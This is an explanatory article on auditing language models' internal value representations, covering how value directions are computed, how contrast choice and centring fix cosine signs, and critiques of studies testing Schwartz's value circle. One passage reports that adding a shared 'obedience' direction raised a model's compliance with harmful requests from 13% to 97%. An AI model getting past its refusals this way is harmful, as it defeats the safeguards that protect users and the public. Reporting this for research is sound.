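# How the choice of value words shapes what audits of a model's internal representations find

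## From a list of value words to directions inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People take advice from these models and let them act on their behalf, so developers and regulators have reason to ask what values the output reflects, such as whether a model leans towards obedience or independence, or towards fairness or loyalty. In a representation-based value audit, auditors try to learn this from the model's internal activations rather than from its answers alone.

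A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it computes thousands of numbers for each word, called activations, which a researcher can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The auditor starts with a value vocabulary, which is a fixed list of value concepts with definitions and examples for each. For each concept, the auditor computes a direction in the space, then infers the model's "value structure" from how the directions lie relative to one another. The resulting structure depends on the model, the choice of concepts, and the definitions and examples used to represent them, and these influences are hard to separate.

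### Why not ask the model?

Psychologists measure human values with questionnaires, and researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. In one, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents rate how close they feel to short descriptions of people. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work in *Large language model psychometrics* and found the resulting profiles fragile. The profiles shift with the wording of the prompt, models tend to give socially desirable answers, and the values they report on questionnaires often differ from those they express in open conversation. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a more controlled test, which matched questionnaire statements to scenarios that call for the corresponding behaviour and had people check the matches. Across 25 models and four personality traits, models' self-descriptions were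 a poor guide to their behaviour.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) avoids a possible problem with questionnaires designed for people by drawing its traits from the behaviour of language models. The questionnaire's scales were internally very consistent (at least 0.93 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect), but the scores barely correlated with human ratings of the same models. On one scale close to helpfulness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models and at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A measure can therefore give consistent results without measuring the trait it is named for. Psychologists say such a measure lacks construct validity, and an audit of activations can lack it too.

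*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the values that people and models declare on the Portrait Values Questionnaire with the values they show when making choices in scenarios, and finds a weak match for both. One likely weakness of questionnaires designed for people, according to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), is that the purpose of a question is easy to see.

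These results only support observing models' behaviour, which does not require examining their activations. But examining activations may let an auditor go beyond the situations that a behavioural tester thought to stage, because the auditor can follow a direction inside the model through any text, if that direction really represents loyalty. The auditor can also change the activations and see whether the output changes, a causal test that no questionnaire allows. An audit of activations still depends on the list of value words, so one that takes its concepts from the Portrait Values Questionnaire will miss whatever that questionnaire leaves out.

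### The recipe

The process starts with a list of value words and texts that represent each one. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 40 short sentences for each of six moral concepts. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a larger pool of candidate sentences from handwritten samples, and automatic filters removed the weak ones.

To get a usable direction from examples of a value, the auditor needs other texts to compare them with. The average activation over texts about care alone would mostly reflect that they are English sentences of a certain kind. Reblitz-Richardson paired every moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. Using one pool of neutral text for all the values takes less work. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*,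 compared each concept with its opposite. For harmfulness, they compared a request for a tutorial on making a bomb with a request for one on making breakfast. The auditor can also compare each value with the other values on the list, which requires no neutral text.

Next the auditor chooses which layer to read and at which words, then runs all the texts through the model and records the activations. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over all the words of a sentence, while Xu and colleagues took only the activation at the last token, which is the last word or piece of a word.

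There are two common ways to get from these points to a value direction. The simpler is the difference of means, which *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activations, writes out in full. With n⁺ examples x⁺ of the value and n⁻ contrast texts x⁻, the direction is

v = (1/n⁺) Σ x⁺ − (1/n⁻) Σ x⁻

that is, an arrow from the average contrast text to the average example. Where every example has its own partner, as in the work of Xu and colleagues, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same arrow.

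The alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from activations to tell whether a concept is present. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is an activation, w is a set of weights with one number per dimension, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the text is an example of the value. Training adjusts w and b until p is high on the examples and low on the contrast. The auditor then discards p and keeps w, scaled to length 1, as the direction. Reblitz-Richardson fitted 2,049 such numbers to 64 training sentences per concept. With so few sentences in so many dimensions, a great many different directions separate the two groups perfectly, so Reblitz-Richardson also retrained each probe on 200 random resamples to check how far its direction wandered. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares ways of building directions, found that probes matched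 or beat the difference of means on easy concepts and fell behind on hard ones.

To compare two directions the auditor computes their cosine similarity:

cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

The numerator multiplies the two directions coordinate by coordinate and adds the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The cosine is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. A list's value geometry is the pattern of cosines between the directions for every pair of its words.

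So far the auditor has only shown that the model's activations differ between, for example, texts about loyalty and other texts. A model can represent a value without being committed to it, just as it needs some representation of cruelty to write convincing villains. Auditors usually test for an effect on behaviour by steering the model. They replace each activation x with x + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength, and check whether the output changes as predicted. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) applies steering to Schwartz's values, with one direction for each value a user wants the model to express.

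### An example: 171 words for emotions

In April 2026, Anthropic used this recipe on a large scale to study its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) started from 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", rather than value words, but followed the same steps. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should have become apparent, and then averaged over each emotion's stories. They subtracted the mean across all emotions, so that each emotion was contrasted with the rest of the list. They also removed from each direction the main ways activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

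The direction for fear lay close to the one for anxiety, and the directions for joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity. For the 45 emotions that people had rated for pleasantness, the ratings correlated at 0.81 with position on the axis along which the 171 directions varied most. Sofroniew and colleagues gave these results little weight because they expected a simple text-embedding program to find similar structure in the stories, or even in the emotion words alone.

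Their steering experiment is stronger evidence that the directions affect the model's choices. The model chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into a rating for each activity, as chess federations do for players. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read half of the activities raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. This doesn't establish that each of the 171 directions does what its name suggests, since a single broad difference between pleasant and unpleasant could produce much of the result.

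Steering does not work for every kind of concept. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed directions for mathematical concepts in the same way and added them while models answered everyday questions. In the larger of two models, 48 of 53 concepts became more prominent in the response, as measured by activations along those same directions. A separate model that compared the texts detected no difference in at least 95% of cases, although it did detect a single relevant sentence that Gangloff inserted by hand. An auditor who scores steering with the directions being tested can therefore measure an effect that readers would not find in the text.

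### Four kinds of list

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built his list of values to describe what motivates people in every culture. His *Basic Human Values* derives ten values from the needs of individuals, social interaction and groups: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. The theory predicts that these values form a circle on which neighbours, such as power and achievement, have similar motives, and distant values, such as power and universalism, conflict. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, divides the same circle into 19 values. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026), an audit of steering directions, uses a version with 20 values and, as its own simplification, spaces them evenly, 18 degrees apart. Neighbours should then have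 a cosine of 0.95, values five steps apart a cosine of 0, and values on opposite sides a cosine of −1.

Moral Foundations Theory has a different purpose, which is to explain why people, especially political camps, disagree about right and wrong. According to *Moral Judgment*, a page on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's website, a few innate psychological systems underlie moral intuition, and each culture builds its own virtues on top of them. The usual six are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The theory predicts a looser structure than Schwartz's does. Care, fairness and liberty should group together as foundations that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as foundations that bind people into groups, but the theory doesn't treat any two foundations as opposites. A revised list divides fairness into equality and proportionality, and Abootorabi and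 colleagues count proportionality among the binding foundations, so the auditor's choice of version can change the grouping being tested.

Virtue lists name qualities of good character. The best known in psychology came from a three-year project on what helps people thrive, which Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman led with 55 social scientists, according to the VIA Institute on Character. *Character Strengths*, a page from the test publisher Hogrefe, describes 24 character strengths grouped under six virtues that recur across philosophical and religious traditions. An auditor can use these groups as families of values to look for, but the list doesn't identify conflicts between values because every entry is an admirable quality.

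An AI constitution is a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave, both for training the model and for judging its output. Anthropic has published one for Claude. The other lists name motives or qualities, but constitutional principles are instructions, often with conditions and exceptions. Somebody has to reduce a principle to a concept with clear examples before an auditor can compute a direction for it. A constitution may rank its principles for cases where they conflict, but an auditor can't infer from the ranking which directions should lie close together, so any geometry the audit tests for has to come from another source.

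### How the contrast can set the sign

When cosines are averaged over a list of value words, the sign can result solely from the contrast used to compute the directions. A negative cosine therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two values conflict, or a positive one that they are related.

Take k values. Write mᵢ for the average activation on the examples of value i, and M for the average of all the mᵢ. Suppose that the auditor contrasts each value with the others on the list, giving each the same weight. The direction for value i is mᵢ minus the average of the other k − 1 means, which works out as

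vᵢ = (k / (k − 1)) × (mᵢ − M)

The factor in front affects only the length. Contrasting with the other values therefore gives the same cosines as subtracting the list's average. And because deviations from an average cancel out, the k directions sum to zero. The squared length of that sum is zero too, and multiplying it out gives

0 = Σ ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ vᵢ · vⱼ

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different values. If every direction has the same length r, the first sum is k r². The second has k(k − 1) terms, each equal to r² times a cosine. So the cosines must add up to −k, and their average must be

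−k / (k(k − 1)) = −1 / (k − 1)

When the directions for k values sum to zero and have equal length, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(k − 1). That is −0.2 for six values and about −0.05 for twenty, whatever the model and texts. A model with random weights would give the same figure. Abrahao (2026) proves this identity in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* and uses it to withdraw earlier findings in which he had taken an average cosine near this value as a sign of learned structure. No set of k directions can have an average cosine below −1/(k − 1), and directions that sum to zero but differ in length have an average somewhat above it.

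Now let the auditor contrast every value with one shared pool of neutral texts, whose average activation is N. Each direction splits into two parts:

vᵢ = mᵢ − N = (mᵢ − M) + (M − N)

The part mᵢ − M belongs to the value. The part M − N is identical for every value on the list, and it is the shared component. Suppose for simplicity that the individual parts all have length c and stand at right angles to a shared component of length s. The average cosine is then

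(s² − c² / (k − 1)) / (s² + c²)

and it climbs towards 1 as the shared component grows:

| Number of values | No shared component | Shared part as long as the individual part | Shared part twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (moral foundations) | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 10 (Schwartz's original list) | −0.11 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 20 (extended Schwartz list) | −0.05 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 24 (character strengths) | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

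Two auditors could thus start from the same model and the same value texts but use different contrasts, and one could report six mildly opposed values while the other reported six closely aligned ones. Gangloff's results for mathematical concepts show how large the effect can be: average cosines were roughly 0.7 to 0.8 against a single baseline and 0.00 after subtracting the list's average. Like a single baseline, neutral twins and opposites leave a component that all the value directions share, because moral sentences all differ from their neutral twins in being moral, and good conduct always differs from bad in being good.

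A large shared component may be a real finding, such as a general signal that a text is about morality. It may also reflect incidental features that the value texts share and the neutral texts lack, such as emotional language, people in conflict, or the habits of the model that wrote them. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. They averaged activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and looked up the words closest to each average. The same five words, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous", were closest to all three. After they subtracted the average over general training text, the closest words included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy, and "victorious" and "triumph" for sports.

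Researchers use "centring" for two different operations. Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the average of general text, and *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) similarly uses the average over 100 unrelated words, because the cosines would otherwise mostly measure what all text has in common. This removes a very general offset but keeps whatever distinguishes moral texts from other texts. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of the 20 value directions themselves, which removes everything the values share and makes the identity apply. That is sensible for an auditor who wants to tell the values apart, but wrong for one who wants to know whether they have anything in common. In Gangloff's comparison, directions centred on the list separated related from unrelated concepts far better than the others did.

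Centring on the list preserves which pairs of values have cosines above the average and which below. It also forces some cosines to be negative, so the existence of opposed values proves nothing. The specific pairs are informative, such as joy and sadness having a negative cosine in Anthropic's study when joy and excitement did not. Schwartz's circle, with 20 evenly spaced values, has an average cosine of exactly −1/19. Any centred list of 20 directions of equal length has the same average, so it will agree with the theory on this point whatever the model represents.

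Centring also makes every direction depend on the whole list. Suppose the average activation in a two-dimensional space is (1, 0) for care and (0, 1) for fairness. If these are the only two values, subtracting their average leaves them pointing in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Adding power to the list, at (−1, −1), moves the average to (0, 0). The cosine between care and fairness is then 0, so their directions are perpendicular, even though the model and the texts about care and fairness haven't changed.

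### Where the auditor chooses

Choosing the list is therefore the first of several decisions by the auditor that can affect the result. Defining the words is another. Schwartz restricts benevolence to the welfare of people with whom one is in frequent contact and assigns concern for everyone else to universalism, so an auditor who relies on the everyday meaning and writes examples about charity to strangers will compute a direction for the wrong value. Many value words, especially "good", have several meanings. The examples also reflect the habits of whoever wrote them, and in Anthropic's study the model under examination wrote them. The choice of contrast can fix the sign of the average cosine, as the arithmetic shows.

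The language of the examples also matters. Xu and colleagues obtained their examples in 15 languages by running English datasets through Google Translate, so their direction for fairness in Swahili comes from translated English sentences about fairness. The last choice is which structure to test for. A correlation with Schwartz's circle measures how circular the geometry is, and a comparison between individualizing and binding foundations measures how far those two groups separate. If a model's values had some third arrangement, both calculations would still produce a number, but we couldn't tell from it what the arrangement was.

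## Schwartz's values: does the circle appear in the model?

Of the four kinds of list, Schwartz's makes the most exact prediction, because his theory implies a cosine for every pair of values. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi and colleagues compared those predictions with directions from seven model families. They report rank correlations of up to 0.51 and conclude that the models' activations reflect the human circle. Their evidence supports a rough grouping of related values but doesn't show that the values form a circle. An audit that used a different contrast found that opposed values had similar directions.

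### Twenty values and their predicted cosines

The list of 20 divides several of Schwartz's original ten values and adds face (one's public image) and humility. In order around the circle, the values are self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, dominance, resources, face, personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, conformity to other people, humility, dependability, caring, universal concern (equality and justice for everyone), nature, tolerance and objectivity. Computational linguists added objectivity, the pursuit of truth, to Schwartz's refined 19 values and chose its place between tolerance and self-direction.

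The predicted cosine for two values k steps apart, counting the shorter way round the circle, is cos(k × 18°). For neighbours such as caring and universal concern, it is 0.95. Achievement is twelve steps from universal concern in one direction and eight in the other, so k = 8 and the predicted cosine is cos 144° = −0.81. The list has 190 pairs of values.

To compute the directions, Abootorabi and colleagues assembled 26,428 examples, each with a question, a target value, an answer in line with that value and an answer meant to be neutral. They drew 911 examples from psychological questionnaires and the other 25,517 from *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023), which contains 9,324 arguments from online debates, newspaper editorials, religious texts and other sources. Three crowdworkers marked the values behind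 each argument. Abootorabi and colleagues turned the argument's conclusion into a question, used its human-written reason as the value-aligned answer, and had a language model write the neutral one.

The prompts for the "neutral" answers asked the model for some kind of objection, such as a practical difficulty, a counterexample, a side effect, or a reason why the value-based argument fails, so the label is loose. Comparing these answers with the human ones therefore also compares machine writing with human writing, and objection with support. Both differences should be much the same for all 20 values, so Abootorabi and colleagues remove most of their effect by subtracting the average of the 20 directions. When they checked 100 of the generated answers by hand, 89 were valid. Most of the failures still expressed the value or differed too little from the human answer.

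### Correlations with the circle

Abootorabi and colleagues used seven steering methods to compute directions from 200 examples per value. Contrastive activation addition takes the difference between the mean activations on answers that align with the value and on answers that don't. Sparse activation steering computes a similar difference using the features of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. It discards features that both kinds of answer share. Three other methods search for any direction that makes the model choose the value-aligned answer, ignoring where the texts lie in activation space. A baseline uses the mean activation on the aligned answers alone.

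The measure of fit is Spearman's rank correlation between the 190 measured cosines and the 190 predicted ones. It is 1 if the two put the pairs in the same order and 0 if they have no relation. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the results were:

| How the directions were computed | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.24 |
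| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Three methods optimised on behaviour | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

None of the correlations for the optimised directions is statistically significant. Yet on the base model these directions raised the rate of value-aligned answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, not far short of the 11.7 points for contrastive addition. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that many different directions can move the model towards the right answer, and optimisation may find any of them, whereas an average difference has to reflect where the model places the texts. So even when a direction steers the model well, an auditor can't infer that its angles to other directions mean anything. The comparison is less clear on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, because the directions without a circle were also much weaker at steering. The optimised directions gained 6 to 7.5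 points there, while contrastive addition gained 17.6.

The comparison with raw activations may not be fair. Abootorabi and colleagues also subtract the average cosine between opposing groups of values from the average within families. The difference was 0.39 for contrastive addition and only 0.0009 for raw activations. Uncentred averages would produce a difference this small, because their cosines are all close to 1. If the raw averages were uncentred, part of the rise from 0.22 to 0.46 comes from centring rather than the steering method.

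Larger models usually fitted the circle better. With contrastive addition, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and from 0.13 to 0.41 as Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 12 billion. The pattern did not always hold across model families, since Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters scored 0.38, below the 0.41 of a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion. Abootorabi and colleagues infer that larger models develop richer representations of values. But larger models may instead separate the texts more cleanly, so that 200 examples give a less noisy estimate of the same structure.

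Small differences between models deserve little weight. Abootorabi and colleagues report 0.37 for contrastive addition on Llama-3.1-8B in their comparison of model families, but 0.50 for the same method and model in their comparison of steering methods. That gap is about as large as the gain from quadrupling the size of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The decline after instruction tuning is consistent across the methods that found a circle, but it was measured in only one pair of models.

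### Can shared examples produce the pattern?

Many of the arguments are examples of more than one value. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), which reanalysed part of the collection, reports that annotators were instructed to select between one and five values per argument. Since 9,324 arguments yielded 25,517 examples, each has at least 2.7 value labels on average. Two directions could therefore look alike because the auditor computed them partly from the same texts.

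A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Write the estimated direction for value i as

dᵢ = sᵢ + eᵢ

where sᵢ is the true direction and eᵢ is the sampling error, which arises because the auditor averages n particular texts and not every possible text about the value. Suppose that the true directions for values i and j are unrelated, so sᵢ · sⱼ = 0, and that each has squared length S. Each text deviates from the true direction by an independent random amount with squared length σ², so the error in an average of n texts has an expected squared length of E = σ²/n.

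Now let a fraction f of the texts be the same for both values. The deviations of these fn texts enter both averages, each with weight 1/n, so the expected product of the two errors is

eᵢ · eⱼ = fn × σ²/n² = fE

All the other products average out to zero. The expected cosine is then approximately

fE / (S + E)

which is f/2 if signal and sampling error are equally strong. Two values with no relation in the model would have a cosine of about 0.2 if they shared 40% of their examples.

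For the largest categories, the overlap must be much smaller than that. The dataset has 3,018 examples of personal security and 2,927 of universal concern, and Abootorabi and colleagues sampled only 200 of each. Even if almost every argument about one were also about the other, two independent random samples would share only about 13 texts, enough for a cosine of 0.03. Samples from small categories can overlap more. With 296 examples of hedonism and 446 of stimulation, the samples could share about 90 texts, which would give a cosine of about 0.2. These two values are neighbours on the circle, so any overlap between them improves the fit.

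A second effect doesn't require any text to appear twice. If a fraction f of the texts about value i also express value j, and the reverse, the average for i contains some of j's direction, and the average for j some of i's. With unrelated true directions of length 1, the averages are sᵢ + f sⱼ and sⱼ + f sᵢ, and their cosine is

2f / (1 + f²)

At f = 0.2 this is already 0.38. Centring would remove the effect if every pair of values overlapped equally, but people who argue from caring may often argue from universal concern as well. A circle could then appear in the directions because of how people argue, or how annotators read arguments, rather than how the model organises values.

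Overlap can also weaken the circular pattern. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues cite an argument for keeping economic sanctions because they provide security and fair treatment. Its labels are societal security and universal concern, which are seven steps apart on the circle and have a predicted cosine of −0.59. An easy way to check whether the labels as a whole favour the circle is to count how often each pair of values occurs together and correlate the counts with the predicted cosines.

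Abootorabi and colleagues instead recomputed the directions from three altered sets of examples:

| Qwen3.5-9B, base model | Original | Fresh sample | Paraphrased | More single-label texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The fresh sample shares no examples with the original, but each of its texts can still belong to several values. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the labels. Together, these checks make it less likely that the result is an accident of sampling or phrasing, but they don't address overlap between values.

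The last column addresses this, although only about half of its examples had a single label, because some values had too few such examples. The correlations fell by about a third but remained statistically significant. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that the raw baseline fell too, so the different mix of texts may be responsible. That is possible, but overlapping labels would affect the raw averages in the same way. The difference between averaged and optimised directions survived the check, since the optimised ones stayed below 0.08. We don't know how much of the circle would remain if every text had a single label.

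The check on moral foundations avoids the problem because Abootorabi and colleagues used only Reddit comments that at least three annotators had assigned to the same single foundation. They took 200 examples for each of six foundations and tested whether directions within the individualizing and binding groups were more similar than directions from different groups. The average cosine was 0.04 to 0.10 higher within groups than across them for the four methods based on activations. The difference was about 0.001 for raw activations and between −0.03 and 0.03 for the optimised directions.

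This is modest support. The corresponding difference for Schwartz's values was 0.39 with contrastive addition. Six foundations give only 15 pairs, and there are only 15 ways to choose the two foundations for the smaller group. Even if the theory's grouping separated the directions better than every alternative, a grouping chosen at random would have a one in 15 chance of doing as well.

### Would another arrangement fit as well?

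A rank correlation of 0.51 means that distance around the circle accounts for about 26% of the variation in the ranks of how similar the model's directions are. Some of the rest must be noise in the directions. Abootorabi and colleagues also note that people's answers recover the circle only approximately, so we shouldn't expect a perfect match from the model. They don't report the same correlation for human questionnaires, which would be the natural comparison.

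The correlation of 0.51 is the highest of the main results and comes from one method on one model. It fell to 0.45 on a fresh sample, although on Llama-3.1-8B a fresh sample raised the correlation for contrastive addition from 0.50 to 0.53. The p-value, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because it treats the 190 cosines as independent. They come from only 20 directions, so an error in one direction affects 19 cosines. A better test would shuffle the names of the values many times and count how often a random order fits as well as Schwartz's.

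Even a very small p-value would only rule out chance. It wouldn't rule out simpler arrangements that resemble the circle. Suppose that a model divides the values into two halves, from self-direction to societal security and from tradition to objectivity, which is roughly a division between one's own interests and other people. Give every pair within a half the same high cosine and every pair across the halves the same low one, so that there is no order within either half. To find the rank correlation with the circle, count the pairs at each distance:

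- At k steps apart, for k from 1 to 9, there are 20 pairs, and 2k of them cross between the halves.
- At 10 steps apart there are 10 pairs, and all of them cross.

With two clusters, pairs of values in different clusters tend to be far apart on the circle, and the correlation is 0.55. Four unrelated clusters of five neighbouring values give 0.62. Both correlations exceed the best result in the study, although neither arrangement has any circular order beyond the grouping. A score near 0.5 is therefore not enough to tell a circle from two or four clusters. The calculation doesn't show that the model has such clusters, because these arrangements are noise-free and noise would lower their scores.

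One result from Abootorabi and colleagues slightly favours the circle. When they compared the cosines with Schwartz's families and higher-order groups, treated as separate categories, the correlation for sparse steering was 0.39, lower than the 0.51 for the circle. A more direct test would take only pairs of values within one half of the circle or one group and check whether values closer together on the circle still have higher cosines.

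Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, included the kind of control that this audit lacks, although they studied a program that detects values in text rather than the geometry of a model's activations. During training, they penalised the program more heavily for guesses far from the correct value on Schwartz's circle. Basing the penalty on a circle with the values in random order helped just as much. They also adjusted the trained program's output to favour combinations of neighbouring values. Only the true order made the output more consistent with the theory, but they measured consistency by the same circle, so adjusting the output towards it was almost certain to score best.

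### What happens to the other values when one is steered

If the geometry matters for behaviour, adding the direction for one value should promote its neighbours and not its opposites. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of values, Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards the first value and measured the change in value-aligned answers to questions about the second. They then subtracted the average effect of each direction and the average change in each target, because some directions have strong effects on all targets and some targets change easily.

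On Qwen3.5-9B, the remaining effect declined with distance around the circle. Across the ten possible distances, the rank correlation for this decline was between 0.33 and 0.83 for the methods based on activations, and between 0.08 and 0.20 for the optimised methods. Because this result comes from the model's choices, it is better evidence than the cosines alone that the arrangement affects its behaviour.

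Abootorabi and colleagues report that steering raises compatible values and suppresses opposing ones. The claim of suppression is doubtful because they subtracted the averages, which makes the remainders negative for some pairs whatever the model does, just as centring makes some cosines negative. A negative remainder for achievement and universal concern can mean that steering towards achievement still raised universal concern, but by less than usual.

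The overlapping labels matter here too, because an argument with two labels can help to compute the direction for one value and appear in the test questions for the other, unless the researchers kept all uses of an argument on the same side of the split. Fit to the circle predicted transfer only slightly better than steering strength, measured as the gain on the target value. Across 14 combinations of method and model, the main transfer score had a correlation of 0.84 with fit and 0.78 with steering strength.

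### Why other audits disagree

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found a partial fit to the circle with Schwartz's ten original values. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, found that some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, have similar directions. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, concluded that models' value structures differ from human ones. These audits differ in more than their models:

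| Audit | Contrast | Centred on the list? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abootorabi and colleagues | "Neutral" answers, often objections | Yes | Rank correlation over 190 pairs |
| Han and colleagues | Responses that don't express the value | Yes, as part of the test | Fit of ten points to a circle |
| Jin and colleagues | The opposite of the value, in the same situation | No | Inspection of cosines |
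| Kang and colleagues | None, since they used questionnaires | Not applicable | Comparison of causal graphs |

Han and colleagues started from 26,334 questions people had asked chatbots. A language model answered them once without instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise a given value. A second model judged which answers expressed the value. For each value, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction in each condition, then extracted the axis the two directions shared. Directions from either condition also changed the model's behaviour. On the English Portrait Values Questionnaire, they raised the model's ratings by about two points on a six-point scale, and they worked in other languages too.

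The researchers reduced the ten common axes to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which subtracts the average and finds the directions of greatest variation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation. Ten unrelated directions of equal length would give about 22%, so the values lie close to a plane. This doesn't show that they form a circle, because points in a plane can also form a line, a few clusters or any other shape.

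To test for a circle, Han and colleagues rotated and rescaled the points to match Schwartz's arrangement as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch. The fit was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random directions scored 0.23, because choosing the best rotation always produces some resemblance, and shuffling the names of the values gave 0.17. The true order beat shuffled orders in all three models, so the arrangement isn't arbitrary. But in the other two models, the real values scored 0.24 and 0.25, and random directions scored the same to two decimal places.

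The fit to the four higher-order groups was better, at 0.60 to 0.71, but random directions scored 0.53 to 0.56 on that test. Like the calculation with two halves, these results are consistent with models grouping related values but having little finer order. The results also come from instruction-tuned models, in which Abootorabi and colleagues found a weaker circle.

Han and colleagues also found a shared component that has nothing to do with values. For each of the ten values, they subtracted the direction found without instructions from the direction found with them. The ten differences pointed in similar ways, with an average cosine of 0.48, and did not form a circle. Adding their average made models more obedient in general. On one set of harmful requests, the share that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with at least once under nine different system prompts rose from 13% to 97%. If an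 auditor collected examples by instructing the model to express a value, and didn't centre the directions, the measured similarity between values would therefore come partly from this shared obedience component.

The same kind of problem may explain the result for security and self-direction. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 pairs of texts per value, with characters in the same situation embracing the value in one text and acting against it in the other. Pairing reduced one problem, which was that the two sides used different context words. When they had simply asked for texts for and against security, the positive ones were full of words such as "digital" and "online", and 22 of the 25 most frequent context words occurred on only one side. With paired texts, the number fell to 8. They then trained a linear probe for each value and compared the probe weights at the 15th layer of Llama-2-7b-chat.

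Values from the same higher-order group had similar directions, as the theory predicts, but so did some opposed values. Jin and colleagues took this as a sign that models understand some values in ways that conflict with human understanding. The similarity between opposed values may also come from the prompts used to produce the contrasting texts. For all ten values, the prompt for positive texts suggested a satisfying conclusion that reinforced the value, and the prompt for negative texts asked for opposition and resistance to it. Every direction may therefore contain a common difference between embracing something and resisting it.

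Such a component can hide a complete opposition. Suppose that the individual parts of security and self-direction have length 1 and point in exactly opposite ways, and that both directions also contain a shared part of length 2 at right angles to them. Their cosine is

(2² − 1²) / (2² + 1²) = 0.6

Centring, which subtracts the shared part, would change the cosine to −1. Without centring, two directions count as similar if their cosine is above zero, while in the audit by Abootorabi and colleagues they must be more similar than the average pair on the list. Both findings can therefore be correct for the same model. Jin and colleagues have published their texts, so other researchers can centre the directions and check whether security and self-direction are still close together.

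*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a better fit with a looser test, which scores only the order of the values around the circle. The representations in a model trained to judge value-driven behaviour scored 0.75 out of 1. One apparent error was confusing achievement with self-direction, although stimulation and hedonism lie between them on Schwartz's circle. Because the model had specialised training, its score is weak evidence of what an ordinary language model learns from text.

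Kang and colleagues amplified one of 25 sparse autoencoder features at a time while two small models answered questionnaires in 101 settings, 100 of them based on fictional people with different jobs and personalities. From the 2,525 resulting sets of scores, an algorithm inferred which values influence which others. The result is a causal graph, which has no cosines or circular arrangement. The study didn't measure directions for values, and two values that rise together in the graph may have directions at any angle.

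Kang and colleagues made the "human" graph in their main comparison by asking GPT-4o to draw causal links based on Schwartz's theory and common sense, without using any human answers. For their list of values, they chose the 17 scales that had more than 20 questions each, including empathy, resilience, social cynicism and anxiety disorder. Only achievement is also one of Schwartz's ten values.

Graphs inferred from a model's behaviour predicted the effects of steering better than the reference graph, which GPT-4o drew from general knowledge. Steering Gemma-2B with fictional roles produced 69% of the changes that its inferred graph predicted, compared with 51% of those that the reference graph predicted. This favours inferring the graph from a model's behaviour, at least for predicting that model. But 56% of the values that the inferred graph predicted would stay the same also changed.

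## Virtue lists and what they leave out

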